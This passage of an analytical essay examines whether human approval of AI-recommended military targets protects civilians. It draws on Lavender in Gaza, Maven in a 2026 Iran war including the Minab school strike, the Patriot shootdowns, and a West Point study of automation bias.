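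That last rule is easier to satisfy than it looks, because an officer who listens to a phone call to check for a male voice has already added a second basis. The army's requirement of an independent examination of each target is much stronger, and there the two accounts contradict each other, unless the officers were ignoring their own rules. Outsiders can't settle which account is right. Fortune (2024) could not verify what the officers said, and Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when or how widely the army used the systems. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. The 20-second figure is therefore evidence of how some officers say they worked, but it is a poor measure of the whole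 campaign.

Even the more charitable reading weakens the case for individual approval. Suppose a commander decides that a certain score is good enough, and the staff then approve everyone above it with little scrutiny. The real decision is the commander's approval of a target profile, as in version C, even though the procedure looks like version B.

### A school on an old list

American forces used AI heavily in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Their main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven combines satellite, drone and radar data, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Anthropic's AI model Claude, which is built into Maven, ranks the targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24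 hours.

A high total doesn't by itself show that anyone was hurried, because many people can check targets at the same time. But armies also buy this software to save staff. Kahn and colleagues cite an American corps that used Maven and twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite an American ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If twenty people had to review 1,000 targets an hour, each would have 72 seconds per target. Nobody has reported that combination, but more targets and fewer reviewers both reduce the time for each check.

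On the first day of the war, an American missile struck a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Just Security reports that a preliminary military inquiry traced the strike to outdated intelligence. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target. Satellite images showed that the building had been fenced off from the base about ten years earlier and now had bright paint and playgrounds.

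Members of Congress asked whether a human had verified the target, but a human check might not have caught the error. Reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. To find the error, they would have had to compare new satellite images with old ones, and it's unclear whether anyone asked for that. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former analyst who said staff had warned for years that many records were overdue for the review that internal rules required every three to five years.

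The sources disagree about how much AI was to blame. Semafor's sources blame people. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. In October 2026 the Pentagon had still not released their report. Either way, someone had put this particular building on a list, so the strike was a failure of target-specific authorization. A Harpy would not have attacked the school, because the school gave off no radar signal.

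### The Patriot shootdowns

This problem predates machine learning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Patriot system classified the returning Tornado as an incoming anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, believed the missile was heading for them, and fired.

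A British military inquiry later found several causes. The system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications that would have given it a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew's training had done little to prepare them for false alarms. They had the authority to hold fire but no information that would have given them a reason to. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

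People also overrule machines that are right. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### How readily do people accept a wrong identification?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy deserves. Kahn and colleagues describe their experiment as the first direct evidence on it from a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds per picture to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was their own side's or the enemy's. After most answers they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.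 The recommendations were right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials with an AI, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These figures understate the problem because they include the trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

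The civilians' result is less damning given how poorly they did in the practice rounds. They identified only 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and a person who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own guess to the machine's. The cadets identified 77 per cent correctly, but the gap between the groups' results remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

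The study also reports that the cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44 per cent of trials, but this figure is hard to use as evidence that distrust of machines is the bigger danger. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so taken literally the figure would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. It must include many trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues treat it as a rough proxy.

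Sorting aircraft under time pressure is fairly close to what a person does in version B, but the conditions were very different. Each cadet made ten decisions in a survey that took about twelve minutes, for a tiny amount of course credit, and no lives were at stake. More importantly, the participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. In version B the machine's answer comes first, and the person may never know what they would have thought without it. That probably makes a wrong suggestion harder to resist, though this experiment can't show by how much. The experiment also didn't test whether people overlook things that the software has failed to flag. An approver in version B could easily do this, for example by assuming that nobody is near a vehicle because the software has marked no people.

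Better software may even make the human check worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more such errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This makes sense, since somebody who has approved 200 correct matches in a row will look less carefully at the next one. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine likewise said they checked more at first and stopped once Lavender seemed to be accurate.

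### A call to halt target recommendations

In March 2026 the organisation Article 36, which has long demanded a human judgement on every attack, addressed AI systems that recommend targets but formally leave that judgement to a person. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until there are international rules. The rules should keep such systems from becoming the *primary* basis for decisions about life and death. States would have to disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results, and people could refuse to have their personal data used in the systems.

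The word "primary" would matter. The Israeli army's rule excludes software only as the *sole* basis, so a quick extra check is enough to comply. Under Guyot and Moyes's rule, somebody would have to ask whether the officer would have approved the target without the software's score. Their reply to those who expect AI to spare civilians is also fair, though limited. They point out that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation, and they don't think imagined benefits should outweigh that pattern.

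Their demand for a halt on recommendations would stop an army from using AI to flag air-defence vehicles for an analyst who has ten minutes to study each one, even though Article 36 accepts that a navy may use a missile-defence gun that fires without anyone's approval. Using the analyst seems safer, at least on land. Guyot and Moyes could answer that the gun shoots at missiles over open water, while the recommendation systems now in use sort through people's phone records. That is a good reason to halt systems like Lavender, but a much weaker one to halt software that recognises missile launchers.

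Woodcock and Dorsey blame the working conditions more than the software. Reviewers see more proposals in less time, on a screen that hides where the data came from, and end up "ratifying outputs" when they should be questioning the intelligence. The two lawyers regard what planners call inefficiency as the time in which people verify, doubt and make legal assessments. They also worry that the legal standard will slip. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would do, and approving targets at this pace may start to look reasonable if every commander does it.

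### What a person can add

Human approval can still help. Suppose the software in version B flags a missile launcher, and the analyst sees laundry strung between its rails and two bicycles leaning against a wheel. The vehicle is a wreck, and a family has moved in beside it. Few engineers would think to include laundry in a target profile, but most people would hesitate if they saw it. The analyst can also decline a strike that would be lawful. If the strike goes ahead, investigators can ask the analyst what was on the screen, whereas the commander in version C can answer only for a forecast of the attack.

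However, this kind of accountability can fall on the wrong person. If an analyst has only 20 seconds per target because a general wanted more strikes, the analyst's name is on the approval even though the general made the decision that mattered. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that it becomes harder to trace who knew what as people and machines share the work.

Unlike a person, a profile can be tested thousands of times and isn't affected by fatigue or grief. One of the officers in the +972 investigation defended Lavender this way, saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier. He was talking about human targets, for which profiles are least suitable, but his argument is stronger for radars. In an area with little civilian traffic, where the invented figures used earlier put the share of wrong strikes at 1.5 per cent, a person would have very few mistakes to catch.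 A person in a hurry might add some, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

So the comparison between versions B and C depends on where each is used, and an army may use them in different places. A commander who knows that an analyst will approve every strike may feel free to send the munitions over a town. If the analyst then has 20 seconds per vehicle, the people in the town are worse off than if the army had used version C and confined the munitions to an empty plain. Individual approval helps when an army adds it to the limits on area, time and type of target, but it can do harm when the army uses it to replace them.

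### When approval is more than a formality

An approver needs enough time to check whatever could change the decision, and how long that takes depends on the target. Twenty seconds may be enough to tell a missile launcher from a bus in a clear picture, but it is far too short to find out who sleeps in a house. Commanders largely determine how much time approvers have, because they decide how many targets to process and how many people will check them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party which deliberately shortens the time for verification can't use lack of time as an excuse. That seems right, because the law already requires whatever human check is feasible.

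More time to review a target helps little if the reviewer has no independent information. Suppose that software proposes 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, and that a careful reviewer catches 80 per cent of the mistakes they can see. If the reviewer has fresh sources for every target, 2 wrong proposals get through on average. Now suppose that 8 of the 10 mistakes come from an outdated record, and that the reviewer consults the same record. The reviewer can see only the other 2 mistakes and catches 1.6 of them on average, so 8.4 get through. Minab looks like a case of this kind. A recent photograph might have saved the school, but a second or third approver with the same file probably would not have.

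The approver must also be free to reject targets. The +972 sources said they had to treat Lavender's output much like an order, and that superiors shouted at them for more targets. Someone under that pressure can reject a target or two, but not one in ten, even if one in ten is wrong. Rejections also show developers where the software fails, but RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

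A military could test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by adding known civilian vehicles to the queue of proposed targets and counting how many they approve. Airport security services sometimes run a similar test, inserting images of fictitious weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners are paying attention. If the military's reviewers approve nearly all of the civilian vehicles, the approval step gives civilians almost no protection, even if the manual requires human judgement.

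No army appears to have published such figures, or how often its reviewers reject what the software proposes. There also seems to be no public study comparing versions B and C against the same targets, and no experiment on experienced targeting officers who see the machine's answer first and make hundreds of decisions under pressure. The best numbers come from students with a few minutes to spare. Unnamed officers supplied the most alarming ones, and their army denies what they say. Militaries that log their targeting software could fill much of this gap, because the logs should record how long each reviewer looked, which sources they opened and how often they refused.
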